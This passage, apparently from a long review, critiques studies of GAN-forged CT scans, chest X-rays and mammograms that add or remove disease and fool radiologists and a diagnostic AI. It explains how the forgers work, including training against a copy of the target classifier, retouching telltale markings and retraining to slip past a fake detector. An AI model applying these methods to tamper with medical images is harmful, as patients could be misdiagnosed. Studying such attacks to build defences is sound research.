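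An added tumour does not meet the second condition, because the radiologists' task was to find nodules. They noticed the added tumours and examined them closely enough to diagnose cancer, but misjudged them as real. Inattention could explain only why they missed subtler traces of tampering, such as odd noise or a slightly blurred edge.

Inattentional blindness explains missed removals somewhat better than missed additions, since the radiologists had no reason to inspect normal-looking lung. Hults and colleagues describe experiments in which people more often noticed an unexpected object when it resembled the things they were tracking. The gorilla that radiologists missed was dark, while the nodules they were looking for were bright. A radiologist looking for bright nodules could likewise miss a patch of dark lung with the wrong texture. However, inattentional blindness means missing something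 fully visible, and a good removal may leave nothing visible.

Studies of inattentional blindness sometimes end with a round in which people only have to look for the object, to check that they can see it when they try. The warned radiologists had a similar task, although they also had to look for added and real tumours. They found two of the 30 removals. If inattention had been the main problem, the warning should have helped much more.

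Telling radiologists what to look for can make a large difference when the evidence is in the image. Hults and colleagues cite a study of MRI scans from 60 patients with known lesions. Neuroradiologists doing a routine reading missed lesions in 21 of the patients, while two radiologists told to look for that type of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 of the 60. By contrast, the warning in the CT-GAN study barely changed the results for removed tumours, most likely because the removals left too little evidence in the image. The warning did reduce misdiagnoses for added tumours, so inattention may have contributed more to those errors.

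### Whether more radiologists would have changed the result

Mirsky and colleagues used only three radiologists, but they note that medical studies often use that number. They also measured how much the radiologists and the AI agreed in their diagnoses. The score was 0.84 out of 1, from which they concluded that adding more radiologists would probably not affect the results.

The score measures how closely these three radiologists agreed, and they could agree closely without being typical of their profession, so it does not support that conclusion. If one radiologist in four could reliably recognise CT-GAN's forgeries, three chosen at random would include no such radiologist 42% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75), and the study's results would then look much as they do now.

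The readers' agreement was also about diagnosis, whereas the question here is whether they could recognise fake scans. Most of the scans either contained a large tumour, real or added, or appeared to contain none, so the readers naturally gave the same diagnosis for most of them. The warned trial suggests that they would not agree about which scans were fake. One radiologist marked four of ten untouched places as removals, and another marked none of six. In the later ChatGPT study by Tordjman and colleagues, the 17 readers varied widely in how well they sorted real X-rays from fake ones, and three readers could have come from anywhere in such a range.

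The study also cannot show whether experience helps. In the unwarned trial, the radiologists with two, five and seven years of experience diagnosed cancer in two, three and four, respectively, of the 30 patients with removed tumours. The count rises with experience, but only by one patient at each step, and at least one of the correct diagnoses came from an artifact. None of the three had the decades of practice that a senior chest radiologist might have.

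A hospital could also have several radiologists read each scan and follow up whenever any one of them reported cancer. This would not have helped with added tumours, because each of the 30 scans misled at least two of the three radiologists, and more readers would only create more chances to report the false tumour. It might have helped a little with removed tumours. Together, the three radiologists caught between four of the 30 cancer patients, if their correct diagnoses overlapped as much as possible, and nine, if they did not overlap at all. The agreement score hints at the higher end of that range, since it would have been about 0.93 with the greatest possible overlap. (This assumes that the published score compares diagnoses of whole patients, which Mirsky and colleagues do not make clear.) At best, the three radiologists together would still have missed 21 of the 30 patients.

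If inattention explains part of the problem, another reader with a different task may help more than one with the same instructions. Hults and colleagues recommend this for medical errors generally, because a reviewer with different expectations might notice what the first reader had no reason to look for. Here, the second reviewer could check the scan only for signs of editing. The warned trial did not test this, since each radiologist had to diagnose and look for editing at the same time.

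Other researchers could test the claim about additional readers with the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Deepfakes* (2020), which provides the scans from both trials and the location and true status of each real, added or removed tumour. A new study could give the same 100 scans to 20 or 30 radiologists with a wide range of experience. Ideally, it would also include many more untouched scans than the original 30, to measure false alarms as precisely as missed fakes.

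## Chest X-rays given a false enlarged heart: the Jekyll study

CT-GAN forges a tumour by refilling a small cube of lung. An enlarged heart cannot be added that way, because it changes the outline of an organ that takes up much of the chest. Mangaokar and colleagues, at Virginia Tech and the University of Virginia, built a GAN called Jekyll that redraws a healthy patient's whole chest X-ray with an enlarged heart, while keeping the ribs and lungs recognisable as that patient's. Three hospital doctors who did not know about the fakes saw an enlarged heart in most of them, almost as often as in real X-rays of people with the condition. When the team asked the doctors to pick out the fakes, they did no better than guessing. However, none of the three was a radiologist, and they saw only fakes that an AI classifier had rated as clearly diseased.

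### Changing the disease but not the patient

Jekyll aims to create an X-ray that shows a chosen disease but still looks like it came from the same patient. Mangaokar and colleagues argue that swapping in an X-ray from someone who really has an enlarged heart might fail, because doctors can compare it with the patient's earlier X-rays, and a differently shaped chest would expose the swap.

The team started from CycleGAN, the method used on the Zurich mammograms. On its own, CycleGAN tended to return the healthy X-ray almost unchanged, because the difference between a normal and an enlarged heart can be subtle. The team added two penalties, each calculated by a separate neural network. The first network estimates the probability that the redrawn X-ray shows an enlarged heart, and the penalty is high when that probability is low. The second network had learned to recognise patients from their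 X-rays. The team ran the original and the redrawn image through it and penalised differences between the features it extracted. For enlarged hearts, the generators had to minimise this total:

total penalty = 20 × realism + 50 × disease + 25 × identity + 200 × cycle

The realism and cycle terms come from CycleGAN. The four terms are on different scales, so their weights do not show which matters most. The team determined which did by removing terms and retraining. They tested each version on healthy X-rays, using a second disease classifier and a second identity classifier, both trained on different patients than the first pair were.

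| Version | Classified as showing an enlarged heart | Classified as the right patient |
|---|---|---|
| Full Jekyll | 82.8% | 95.2% |
| No disease penalty | 49.4% | 94.6% |
| No identity penalty | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Neither (CycleGAN alone) | 45.2% | 94.2% |
| Pix2Pix, an older GAN | 62.2% | 0.3% |

The disease penalty made the largest difference. The identity penalty helped less, because the cycle term already preserves most of the anatomy. Pix2Pix had neither the identity penalty nor the cycle term. It normally learns from matched pairs, but none existed, so the team trained it on random pairs of healthy and diseased patients. It produced many enlarged hearts, but almost always in an unrecognisable chest.

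Newer image editors still have this trade-off. *An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation* (2026) reports that earlier tools add disease successfully but alter the patient's identity. In *Scaling Generative Foundation Models for Chest Radiography with Rectified Flow Transformers* (2026), the model that best preserved identity was less effective at editing. One solution is to copy the original pixels back outside the edited region. Afaq and Raza (2026) did this in *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing*, on images with 16 times as many pixels as Jekyll's. Two readers judged that 93.3% of 240 edits made the requested change without damaging anything else.

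Software can detect that a chest X-ray belongs to the wrong patient, but it is less certain that a doctor would notice. In *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature*, Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2022) trained a network to decide whether two X-rays came from the same person, using the same public collection as Jekyll. It reached an AUC of 0.994, relying mainly on the shape of the lungs and ribs, and new signs of disease barely affected it. In a small study by Tridandapani, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2013), *Increasing rate of detection of wrong-patient radiographs*, ten radiologists compared recent chest X-rays with earlier ones, unaware that some pairs came from two different people. They noticed only 3 of 24 mismatches. Simply substituting another patient's X-ray might therefore also get past a busy doctor, and preserving the patient's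 identity probably matters more against software or a doctor who is already suspicious.

The Jekyll study did not test with people whether the altered X-rays still looked like the same patient's. Its doctors judged single X-rays without earlier images for comparison, so the 95.2% figure for identity comes only from a classifier.

A heart that suddenly doubles in size between two visits could also raise questions, even in the right chest. To imitate gradual disease, the team blended the healthy and the redrawn X-ray:

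intermediate image = α × redrawn image + (1 − α) × healthy image

Raising α from 0.25 to 0.5 and then 0.75 makes the disease look progressively worse. One of the three doctors looked at several such examples and found the stages plausible. This is weak evidence, because blending two heart outlines of different sizes might leave a faint double edge instead of a medium-sized heart, and the team did not test whether doctors would notice such an edge.

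### Part one: diagnosing without a warning

In the first part of the test, each doctor read 150 X-rays in five sessions of 30, with no time limit. Fifty were real X-rays of healthy patients, 50 were real and showed an enlarged heart, and 50 were fakes made by Jekyll. The doctors chose "disease", "no disease" or "other" for each image, and did not know that any were fake. The team discarded five of the 450 answers because the doctor was unsure, for example when the heart was hard to see.

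On the real X-rays, the doctors' mean accuracy was 0.868, and the majority verdict was right 90.9% of the time. (The table of individual results gives the third doctor 91.8%, which is probably a misprint for 81.8%, the only figure that fits the mean and the doctor's listed error rates.) The published votes and error rates also allow a comparison of the three kinds of image:

| Images | Majority saw an enlarged heart | All three saw one | Share of individual readings |
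|---|---|---|---|
| 50 real, healthy | 6% | not reported | 8% |
| 50 real, enlarged heart | 88% | 60% | 82% |
| 50 fake | 80% | 60% | 79% |

Jekyll altered X-rays of healthy people to show an enlarged heart. Doctors saw one in about 79% of their readings of these fakes, compared with 8% for real healthy X-rays.

Mangaokar and colleagues also found no statistically significant difference between the majority verdicts on fake and real diseased images (p = 0.41). The majority saw the disease in 40 of the 50 fakes and 44 of the 50 real images. With so few images, the true gap could be zero or as large as about 22 percentage points, so the result does not show that the two were equally convincing.

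### Why 80% and 82.8% are not comparable

A majority of the doctors saw an enlarged heart in 80% of the 50 fakes they were shown. The classifier labeled 82.8% of the fakes made from all 6,235 healthy X-rays in the test set as having an enlarged heart. These similar percentages don't show that humans and AI are equally easy to fool, because the doctors' fakes were drawn only from those to which the same classifier had given a disease probability above 0.8.

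By design, the classifier was confidently wrong about all 50 fake X-rays shown to the doctors. A majority of the doctors disagreed with it on 10 of them, seeing no disease. Most of this disagreement seems to reflect the doctors' ordinary tendency to miss some enlarged hearts, because a majority also missed the disease in 6 of the 50 real diseased X-rays, which had passed the same filter.

The filter also removed every fake that the classifier rated doubtful or healthy. Some showed only a slightly enlarged heart, and others were made from X-rays where the heart had no distinct outline. Doctors might have rejected most of these, or accepted some that the classifier did not. The study therefore cannot show how often doctors would be fooled across all of Jekyll's output, or how often they would catch what the classifier misses. Part one supports the narrower conclusion that Jekyll's strongest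 fakes usually mislead doctors like these.

This matters less to a dishonest clinic that wants to bill insurers for unnecessary treatment, because it could run its own classifier and use only the patients whose fakes turned out well. An attacker who wants to harm one particular patient has to use that patient's X-ray, and may get a poor result.

The filter made the comparison between real and fake images fairer, since both had to pass it. But it probably left out real cases that were hard to diagnose, so the doctors' accuracy on real X-rays may be higher than it would be in a clinic.

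The 82.8% figure also has weaknesses. The classifier was only 80% accurate on ordinary X-rays. The team tested only healthy X-rays that the classifier had labelled correctly before they were altered, so Jekyll caused the changed labels. However, Jekyll was trained against another classifier with the same design, so it is not very surprising that its images also fooled this one. The doctors were a more independent test, because no part of the training was fitted to their judgement.

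### Part two: labelling real and fake

The team then told the doctors about the fakes and asked them to label 100 X-rays as real or fake, with no time limit. Half were fake, and all showed an enlarged heart. The three doctors were 48%, 48% and 55% accurate, a mean of 50.3%. Their majority verdict was right only 47% of the time, because combining votes does not help when none of the doctors can tell real from fake.

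The paper also lists false positives and false negatives, without defining which answer counts as positive. If it means "fake", as seems likely, the results were:

| Reader | Fakes called fake | Real images called fake |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | 7 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| Doctor 2 | 5 of 50 | 7 of 50 |
| Doctor 3 | 13 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| Total | 25 of 150 (17%) | 24 of 150 (16%) |

On this reading, the doctors accepted the great majority of the images as real. If "positive" means "real", they called about 84% of the fakes and 83% of the real images fake. Either way, they were about as likely to call a real image fake as a fake one. The third doctor did slightly better, but 55 correct answers out of 100 could easily be luck.

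The instructions may have misled the doctors by describing computer-generated images as typically unrealistic and missing important characteristics of real X-rays. That description fits a crude fake better than a redrawn image of a real patient. This part of the study also did not test whether a warning improves diagnosis.

Real X-rays in the collection carry small markings, usually in the upper right corner, which Jekyll reproduced slightly blurred. Before the test, the team sharpened the blurred markings by blending the originals back in, so that the doctors would concentrate on the anatomy. The near-chance result therefore applies to retouched fakes, and doctors might have recognised some of Jekyll's raw output from the lettering alone. However, an attacker could retouch images the same way, because the process was automatic and the attacker would also have the original X-ray.

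The fakes still contained traces that the doctors could not see. A detector that the team trained on thousands of real and fake X-rays was 99.4% accurate and caught 99% of the fakes. But when the team retrained Jekyll with a second discriminator, the same detector, which had not been trained on these new fakes, caught only 6% of them.

### Whether radiologists would have done better

Two of the doctors were residents (doctors still in specialist training) in internal medicine, and the third was a senior resident in general medicine. All three had experience with chest X-rays, but reading them was not their specialty. In *Family medicine residents' skill levels in emergency chest X-ray interpretation*, family medicine residents diagnosed 58.0% of ten cases correctly, compared with 90.5% for radiology residents. *Interpretation of Thoracic Radiography Shows Large Discrepancies Depending on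 the Qualification* also found large differences between radiologists and residents from other specialties. Neither study tested whether doctors could recognize an enlarged heart. An enlarged heart is easier to see than a faint pneumonia, and the doctors in the Jekyll study were good at diagnosing it in real X-rays.

Radiologists would probably have seen the false disease as well. In *Evaluating diagnostic content of AI-generated chest radiography*, Myong, Yoon and colleagues (2023) used a different GAN to redraw normal X-rays at Jekyll's resolution of 256 × 256. Five board-certified radiologists recognised the enlarged heart in 83.5% of the generated cases but only 48.3% of the real ones, perhaps because the GAN produced unusually obvious examples. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) tested a newer editing tool, and a radiologist and a radiology resident saw an enlarged heart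 in 92% of the images meant to show one. However, the tool often enlarged the heart even when asked for a different disease, which makes the 92% less impressive.

Radiologists might, however, have been better at noticing the fakes. The five in the study by Myong and colleagues were 66.2% accurate at labelling images real or fake. Based on their individual scores, they detected about 58% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 24% of the real images, compared with 17% and 16% for Jekyll's readers. The abstract gives the detection rate as 53.5%, but the individual scores support the higher figure. Part of the gap may come from the images, since the GAN in Myong's study had no identity penalty and its fakes may have been easier to spot.

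Three readers are also too few to show whether doctors can spot the manipulation, because scores can vary widely between groups that small. In Jang, Bae and colleagues (2023), *Image Turing test and its applications on synthetic chest radiographs*, six thoracic radiologists tried to tell real X-rays from wholly synthetic ones. In the first test, three of them averaged 50.2%, almost exactly the score of the three doctors in the Jekyll study, and the other three averaged 84.7%.

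## Mammograms altered to mislead a diagnostic AI, Pittsburgh 2021

Zhou and colleagues, at the University of Pittsburgh, tested altered mammograms on a diagnostic AI and on five doctors who specialise in reading such images, unlike those in the Jekyll study. They used a GAN to add cancer to healthy mammograms and to remove it from cancerous ones. The AI misdiagnosed 69.1% of the altered images whose originals it had classified correctly. The doctors recognised between 29% and 71% of the fakes. After half an hour or less of training on paired examples, two of the five recognised more fakes, but only one of them became more accurate at telling fake from real.

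The readers judged only whether each mammogram was real, not whether it showed cancer. The range of 29% to 71% is therefore how often they detected fakes, and it does not directly show how often the fakes would have misled them about cancer. Zhou and colleagues left that question for future work.

### Two generators, one for each direction

The mammograms came from 1,284 women screened at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center between 2007 and 2014. Biopsies had confirmed cancer in 366 of them. Most of these cancers appeared as masses, and the rest as calcifications (small deposits of calcium). The other 918 women had no cancer, or only benign findings, and stayed free of cancer for at least a year. The set contained 4,346 images, more than six times as many as the Zurich team used.

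The team trained the diagnostic AI on mammograms from 80% of the women, tuned it on those from another 10% and tested it on those from the remaining 10%. The AI processes each mammogram in overlapping patches, each large enough to contain most tumours, and its output depends on the strongest signals. One small suspicious area can therefore determine the result for the whole breast. The AI's AUC on the test images was 0.82, which is moderately good.

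One generator learned to make healthy mammograms look cancerous, and the other learned the reverse. As in the Zurich study, each redraws the entire breast, and nobody marks where a tumour is or should go. But while CycleGAN preserves the patient's anatomy by requiring that a second generator can restore the original, Zhou and colleagues simply penalised each generator for changing the image:

penalty = (fake − original)² / original² − realism score

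The squares are summed over all pixels. The discriminator produces the realism score, which rises as the fake becomes more like real images of the opposite diagnosis. The generator was first trained to copy its input almost exactly, and only then to make changes that would raise the score. Because most of a breast looks much the same with or without a tumour, the easiest way to reduce the penalty should be to alter a small area. The generators also enlarge images by interpolating between neighbouring pixels, which probably helped to avoid the checkerboard pattern that made the larger Zurich images recognisable as fakes.

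The discriminator started as a copy of the trained diagnostic AI with a new final layer, so the generators were trained against a network closely based on the AI they were meant to fool. An attacker without access to that AI might have less success, although CT-GAN worked without such access.

The team chose visible edits over invisible noise partly because they expected radiologists to notice when an AI's answer did not match an image that looked unchanged.

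### How often the AI changed its diagnosis

The 69.1% figure covers only the images that the AI had classified correctly before the alteration:

| Original image | Correct before alteration | Wrong after alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 44 of 74 (59.5%) | 42 of 44 (95.5%) |
| Healthy | 319 of 364 (87.6%) | 209 of 319 (65.5%) |
| Total | 363 of 438 (82.9%) | 251 of 363 (69.1%) |

Excluding the AI's earlier mistakes makes sense, because an attacker doesn't need to hide a cancer that the AI has already missed. But the AI had missed 30 of the 74 cancer images, so the success rate for removals is based on only 44. The combined success rate of 69.1% is close to the rate for insertions alone because healthy mammograms made up 88% of the 363 images. With equal numbers of healthy and cancer images, it would have been about 80%.

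The AI was fooled less often by inserted cancers than by removed ones, which may simply be because it tended to under-report cancer. It reported cancer in 65.5% of the images with an inserted cancer, compared with 59.5% of those with a real one. It classified 95.5% of the images from which the GAN had removed a cancer as healthy, compared with 87.6% of the real healthy images.

Zhou and colleagues scored each altered test image by the diagnosis it was meant to show, so a high AUC means that the attack worked. The AUC was 0.94 on the altered images, compared with 0.82 on the real ones. If they had used the patients' true condition, as the Zurich study did, the AUC on the altered images would have been 0.06, which means that the AI almost always rated an altered healthy breast as more suspicious than an altered cancerous one.

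The team also ran the test at a lower resolution, 1024 × 832 pixels instead of 1728 × 1408. The AUC on the altered images was only 0.79, so they concluded that larger fakes are more likely to fool the AI. The share of changed diagnoses does not support this. The smaller fakes misled the AI on 38 of 43 removals and 202 of 303 insertions, or 69.4% in total, almost the same as at the higher resolution.

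All these figures describe one AI on one small set of test patients. Shandong Wu, the senior researcher, said in a UPMC press release (2021) that the team was exploring a defence in which the AI learns from fakes prepared in advance. Hao, Arefan and colleagues from the same group later trained a diagnostic AI on a mixture of ordinary and attacked mammograms (*Adversarially Robust Feature Learning for Breast Cancer Diagnosis*, 2024). But their attacks used invisible noise, so their results do not show whether such training would protect an AI against inserted or removed tumours.

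### Five sessions with five breast imaging specialists

Four of the readers were attending radiologists with 14, 13, 12 and 7 years in breast imaging. The fifth was a fellow (a radiologist in further specialist training) with less than a year. All five read the larger images in five sessions and could answer "real", "not real" or "unsure".

| Session | Images | What the readers knew |
|---|---|---|
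| 1 | 100 real | That all were real |
| 2 | 100 real | Nothing about the mix |
| 3 | 215 real, 221 fake | Nothing about the mix |
| 4 | 100 pairs: a real image, its fake version and the difference between them | Which was which |
| 5 | 223 real, 217 fake, all new | Nothing about the mix |

Session 1 let the readers get used to mammograms at reduced resolution. Session 4 was the training, and comparing the sessions just before and after it should show its effect. The training was very basic, as nobody explained the images or answered questions. Each reader spent 19 to 32 minutes on all 100 pairs.

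The readers did not know what proportion of the images were fake, but they could tell from the question that some might be. None of the sessions therefore tested whether readers notice fakes without a warning.

Session 2 contained no fakes, but three of the five readers recognised no more than 60% of its images as real. Reader 4 recognised 60% of the real images in that session and 94% in session 3. Zhou and colleagues suggest that seeing some fakes helped the readers to recognise real images. This is plausible, since a reader who has seen an obvious fake can compare other images with it. Alternatively, readers who expected some fakes and found none may have begun to suspect ordinary images.

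### Detection before and after training

| Reader (years of experience) | Fakes called fake, before | Fakes called fake, after | Real images called real, before | Real images called real, after | Overall accuracy, before | Overall accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 (14) | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% | 61% | 58% |
| Reader 2 (13) | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% | 58% | 57% |
| Reader 3 (12) | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% | 67% | 75% |
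| Reader 4 (7) | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% | 82% | 82% |
| Reader 5 (under 1) | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% | 53% | 46% |

Before training, the readers detected between 29% and 71% of the fakes. This widely quoted range leaves out false alarms, so it is a limited measure of skill on its own. Reader 2 detected more fakes than Reader 3 but called about a third of the real images fake, while Reader 3 made that mistake only once. Reader 4 was clearly the best, with a high detection rate and few false alarms, and Reader 5 performed close to chance.

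News coverage often misdescribed the range. UPMC and AuntMinnie's *Tampered medical images can fool both AI and radiologists*, a trade news report, described it as the readers' accuracy at judging whether images were authentic, but their accuracy on the whole mix of real and fake images was 53% to 82%. Jercich, in *Diagnostic AI may be vulnerable to cyberattacks, UPMC study shows*, wrote that the fakes led human experts to incorrect conclusions, which people could easily take to mean wrong diagnoses.

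The readers' 29% to 71% is not directly comparable with the AI's 69.1%, because the readers judged only whether images were fake, while the AI judged only whether they showed cancer. A high number is good for the readers and bad for the AI. Wu told UPMC that many of the fakes fooled both the AI and the experienced readers, but the study does not report how many. Its published results give separate totals for the AI and the readers, so they do not show how often a reader caught a fake that had fooled the AI.

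Zhou and colleagues argue that detecting a fake protects the patient, because a radiologist who recognises one will not trust any diagnosis based on it. That may be true in a hospital, where the radiologist can ask for another mammogram. But in the second Zurich session, readers spotted nearly all the alterations and still gave misleading cancer ratings.

### Whether the training improved discrimination

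The training did not change the readers' mean accuracy, which was 64% both times. Their mean detection rate rose from 46% to 49%, and the share of real images that they recognised as real fell from 83% to 78%. Results varied widely between readers, however.

Reader 2 became more suspicious after training, catching about 28 more fakes but also calling about 39 more real images fake. The detection rate rose from 51% to 65%, which on its own would suggest that the training had worked, but accuracy barely changed, from 58% to 57%.

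The results by type of image suggest what Reader 2 had become suspicious of:

| Type of image | Reader 2 called it fake, before training | Reader 2 called it fake, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Real cancer | 36% | 69% |
| Inserted cancer | 53% | 72% |
| Real healthy breast | 35% | 47% |
| Removed cancer | 39% | 32% |

Before training, Reader 2 could partly distinguish inserted cancers from real ones. After training, this reader called about seven in ten fake in both groups. The reader may have learned from the pairs that the GAN adds tumours, and then treated any visible tumour as a sign of forgery. Each session had fewer than 40 real cancers, so the percentages are rough, but the rise from 36% to 69% in real cancers called fake is unlikely to be chance.

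This habit tended to produce correct answers because most women in the collection were healthy, so most of the real images showed healthy breasts and most of the fakes showed inserted cancer. In session 3, 183 of the 219 images that were supposed to show cancer were fake, while 179 of the 217 that were supposed to look healthy were real. If the alterations looked as intended, a reader could have called every cancer fake and every healthy breast real, and been right about 83% of the images, slightly better than Reader 4's 82%, without recognising any trace of the GAN.

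Reader 4 evidently didn't use this shortcut, because they recognised 97% of the real cancers in session 3 and all of them in session 5. But the mix of images inflated Reader 2's score. With equal numbers of all four types, Reader 2 after training would have labelled about 52% of the fake images and 58% of the real ones as fake, which is no better than guessing. A fairer test would include as many real cancers as inserted ones.

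Only Reader 3 improved. Detection rose from 35% to 51%, or about 34 more fakes, while the number of real images not recognised as real rose only from one to about seven. This reader may have learned to see traces that the GAN leaves. Or Reader 3, who had been extremely cautious, may have become willing to call a faintly suspicious image fake. Asking readers how certain they are would help to distinguish these explanations. In *High-resolution synthesis of high-density breast mammograms*, readers chose among six levels of certainty, enough to draw an ROC curve for each reader.

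Reader 5's detection of fakes fell from 44% to 27%, and because this reader still failed to recognise 35% of the real images, accuracy dropped to 46%, about the level of guessing. Reader 4 stayed the same. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the training helped all four of the more experienced readers to recognise fakes, with little or no loss of accuracy on real images. The figures support this only for Reader 3, since detection hardly changed for Readers 1 and 4, and Reader 2 became much worse at recognising real images.

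Even these changes may not be due to the training. All five readers received it, so there is no comparison with a reader who did a second batch without training. They had read more than 600 single images and 100 pairs before the last session, so practice could have helped some and tiredness could have hurt others. The final set also used different mammograms, which may have been easier or harder.

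### Answers of "unsure"

In the table, an answer of "unsure" counts as a failure to recognise the image, whether real or fake. The false alarm rate is therefore at most the share of real images not called real.

This matters for Reader 1 but not for Readers 2 and 4, who almost never chose "unsure". After training, Reader 1 failed to recognise about 33 of the 223 real images and answered "unsure" about 26 times in the whole session. If all of those answers were for real images, the reader called only about seven real images fake, a false alarm rate of 3%. If they were all for fakes, the rate was 15%. Before training, it was between 2% and 6%. Reader 1's recognition of real images fell from 94% to 85%, but this could reflect more "unsure" answers rather than more false alarms.

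The methods guide *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends reporting uncertain results separately for each true category, which here means real and fake images. It also describes a cautious approach that counts every uncertain answer as an error. Zhou and colleagues in effect took that approach, which avoids exaggerating the readers' accuracy, but they reported only the total number of "unsure" answers per session. Separating uncertain answers from errors matters in a hospital because a radiologist who is unsure about an image might compare it with an earlier one, while one who is convinced that it is fake might discard it.

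### Inserted cancers and removed cancers

The readers detected removals almost as often as insertions (a mean of 43% versus 46% before training). In the CT-GAN study, by contrast, radiologists who had been warned about tampering found only two of 30 removed tumours.

The most likely reason is that CT-GAN changes only a tiny cube of the scan, whereas the Pittsburgh generators redraw the whole breast. Redrawing can leave traces far from where the tumour was, so a reader can recognise the image as altered without finding the removal. The readers also had only one flat image to search instead of a few hundred slices.

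The evidence on removals is thin because each session included fewer than 40 of them. Zhou and colleagues report that Reader 4's detection of removals rose significantly after training, from 68% (about 26 of 38) to 84% (31 of 37), but this change would not be significant on a standard test. On the smaller images, the two readers who took part found removals much harder to detect than insertions. Before training, one detected 34% of removals and 66% of insertions, and the other detected 11% and 34%.

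Newer methods can remove a lesion without redrawing the whole breast. In *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification*, Garcia, Mourão and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model only on healthy mammograms and used it to refill a marked box around each lesion. At every step, the program restores the original tissue outside the box, with matching noise, so that the new tissue fits it. They aimed to produce extra training images for diagnostic AI, not to deceive anyone.

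A radiologist with more than 35 years of experience rated 70 of these edited images and 30 real healthy ones without knowing which was which. The radiologist gave many images of both kinds only 2 or 3 out of 5 for realism, with the edited ones slightly lower. The refilled tissue looked only slightly less healthy than the tissue in the real images, even though a box marked where to look.

This was a rating task, so it gives no detection rate to compare with Pittsburgh's. The radiologist also criticised the original collection for low contrast and unrealistic soft tissue, which may have made the real images less convincing. In a further test with six radiologists, Garcia and colleagues found that small lesions were easier to erase convincingly than large ones. Early cancers might therefore be easier for an attacker to hide.

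### Reading time, experience and image size

Spending longer on an image was not associated with better detection. Before training, the readers took between 7 and 19 seconds per image. Reader 4 was the fastest and most accurate, while Readers 2 and 5 were the slowest and least accurate. After training, Reader 2 slowed from about 14 to 18 seconds without becoming more accurate, while Reader 3 improved and took about one second longer.

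This suggests that the readers were not missing fakes simply because they rushed. It does not show that speed helps, because there were five readers and people who find a task hard tend to take longer over it. Radiologists in *Eyes Tell the Truth* (2025), a study of real and synthetic chest X-rays, took an average of about 8 seconds to label a real one. Routine mammogram reading is no slower. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, analysed more than 438,000 readings in Norway's national screening programme and found a median of 25 seconds and a mean of 41 per examination, including the time to record a score. An examination normally has four images, so this is roughly 6 to 10 seconds per image.

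Experience did not predict detection either. The reader with 14 years in breast imaging had the lowest detection rate before training, and the one with seven years had the highest. Zhou and colleagues noted this but also suggested that training may work less well for less experienced readers, and they counted Reader 4 among them. That argument depends on Reader 5 alone, because Reader 4 gained nothing from the training but was already much better than the three more senior readers.

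Only Readers 1 and 2 also read the smaller images. Before training, both were more accurate on these than on the larger images, at 77% compared with 61% for Reader 1 and 61% compared with 58% for Reader 2. Zhou and colleagues concluded that larger fakes are more plausible and harder to identify. In Zurich, by contrast, the readers caught nearly all the larger fakes and few of the small ones.

As in Zurich, the two sets may have differed in more than image size. The GAN may have learned better at one size than the other, and anyone who read both sets could have gained practice from the first. Reader 2's results also differed partly because this reader was less suspicious of the small images, detecting fewer of the fakes (31% instead of 51%) but recognising many more of the real images (92% instead of 65%).

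Training on the small images had the same effect. Detection of fakes rose from 61% to 64% for Reader 1 and from 31% to 47% for Reader 2, but recognition of real images fell from 93% to 88% and from 92% to 71%. Neither reader became more accurate overall. Wu had earlier said in AuntMinnie's *Deep learning models could be fooled by fake images*, which covered a conference version of the study with two radiologists, that people could recognise some fakes, especially after training. If these were the same two readers, training had raised their detection rate without making them better at telling fake from real.

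### Whether extra false alarms are tolerable

Zhou and colleagues accept that training may cause more false alarms but consider them relatively tolerable in a clinic, because following up a suspicious image takes some time and labour, while missing an attack could be worse. They call the loss of accuracy on real images slight, which is fair for Reader 3 but not for Reader 2, whose accuracy on these images fell from 65% to 49%.

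Whether the extra work is acceptable depends on what happens after a false alarm. Hovda and colleagues counted about 247,000 screening examinations in Norway in 2024. Radiologists called back 3.2% of the women for further tests, which took about an hour of a radiologist's time per woman. Two radiologists did the initial reading of each examination, and all of this reading took 6.5 person-years.

Suppose radiologists wrongly suspected forgery in 3% of examinations, matching Reader 3's false-alarm rate per image after training. This is optimistic, because an examination has several images and any of them could cause a false alarm. The table compares that rate with Reader 2's 51% for two possible responses to an alarm. The five minutes for checking a file against the original in the hospital's archive is an invented figure.

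| False alarms | Examinations flagged per year | Five-minute check of each file | One-hour recall of each woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% of examinations | About 7,400 | 0.5 person-years | 6 person-years |
| 51% of examinations | About 126,000 | 8 person-years | 100 person-years |

At Reader 3's rate, quick file checks would be manageable, but recalling the women would nearly double the number of recalls and take almost as long as all the initial reading. At Reader 2's rate, even the quick checks would take longer than the initial reading, and recalls would require more than the 70.7 full-time radiologist positions at Norway's breast centres. The FDA's *MQSA National Statistics* (2025) reports about 43 million mammography procedures a year in the United States, where a 3% rate would mean 1.3 million false alarms annually.

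The rate in practice could also be higher than in the last session, where half the images were fake. A clinic is more like session 2, in which every image was real. In that session Reader 4, the most accurate in the study, failed to recognise 40% of the images as real. Session 2 came before the training, so trained readers might do better, but Zhou and colleagues did not test them on another set of only real images.

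Mistaking a real mammogram for a fake can harm the patient as well as take up radiologists' time. After training, Readers 1 and 2 were less likely to recognise a real image as authentic if it showed cancer than if it was healthy (72% against 88% for Reader 1, and 31% against 53% for Reader 2). A woman with cancer may lose only a few days if the suspicion leads to a prompt repeat mammogram, but her cancer will be missed if the radiologist dismisses the tumour as a forgery.

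## X-rays generated by general-purpose AI, 2026

The teams in Zurich, Israel, Virginia and Pittsburgh each had to collect medical images and train a network to forge images. By 2025, anyone could get a plausible X-ray by describing it to ChatGPT. Two studies published in 2026 tested whether radiologists notice such images. Tordjman and colleagues used X-rays from GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model. Seven of their 17 radiologists noticed that there were fakes before anyone told them. Once told, the 17 labelled 75% of the images correctly on average. Wang and colleagues used newer models from OpenAI and Google. Their four radiologists caught just over half of the fakes made from text alone, but only a third of those made from a real X-ray.

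### Diagnosing first, labelling later

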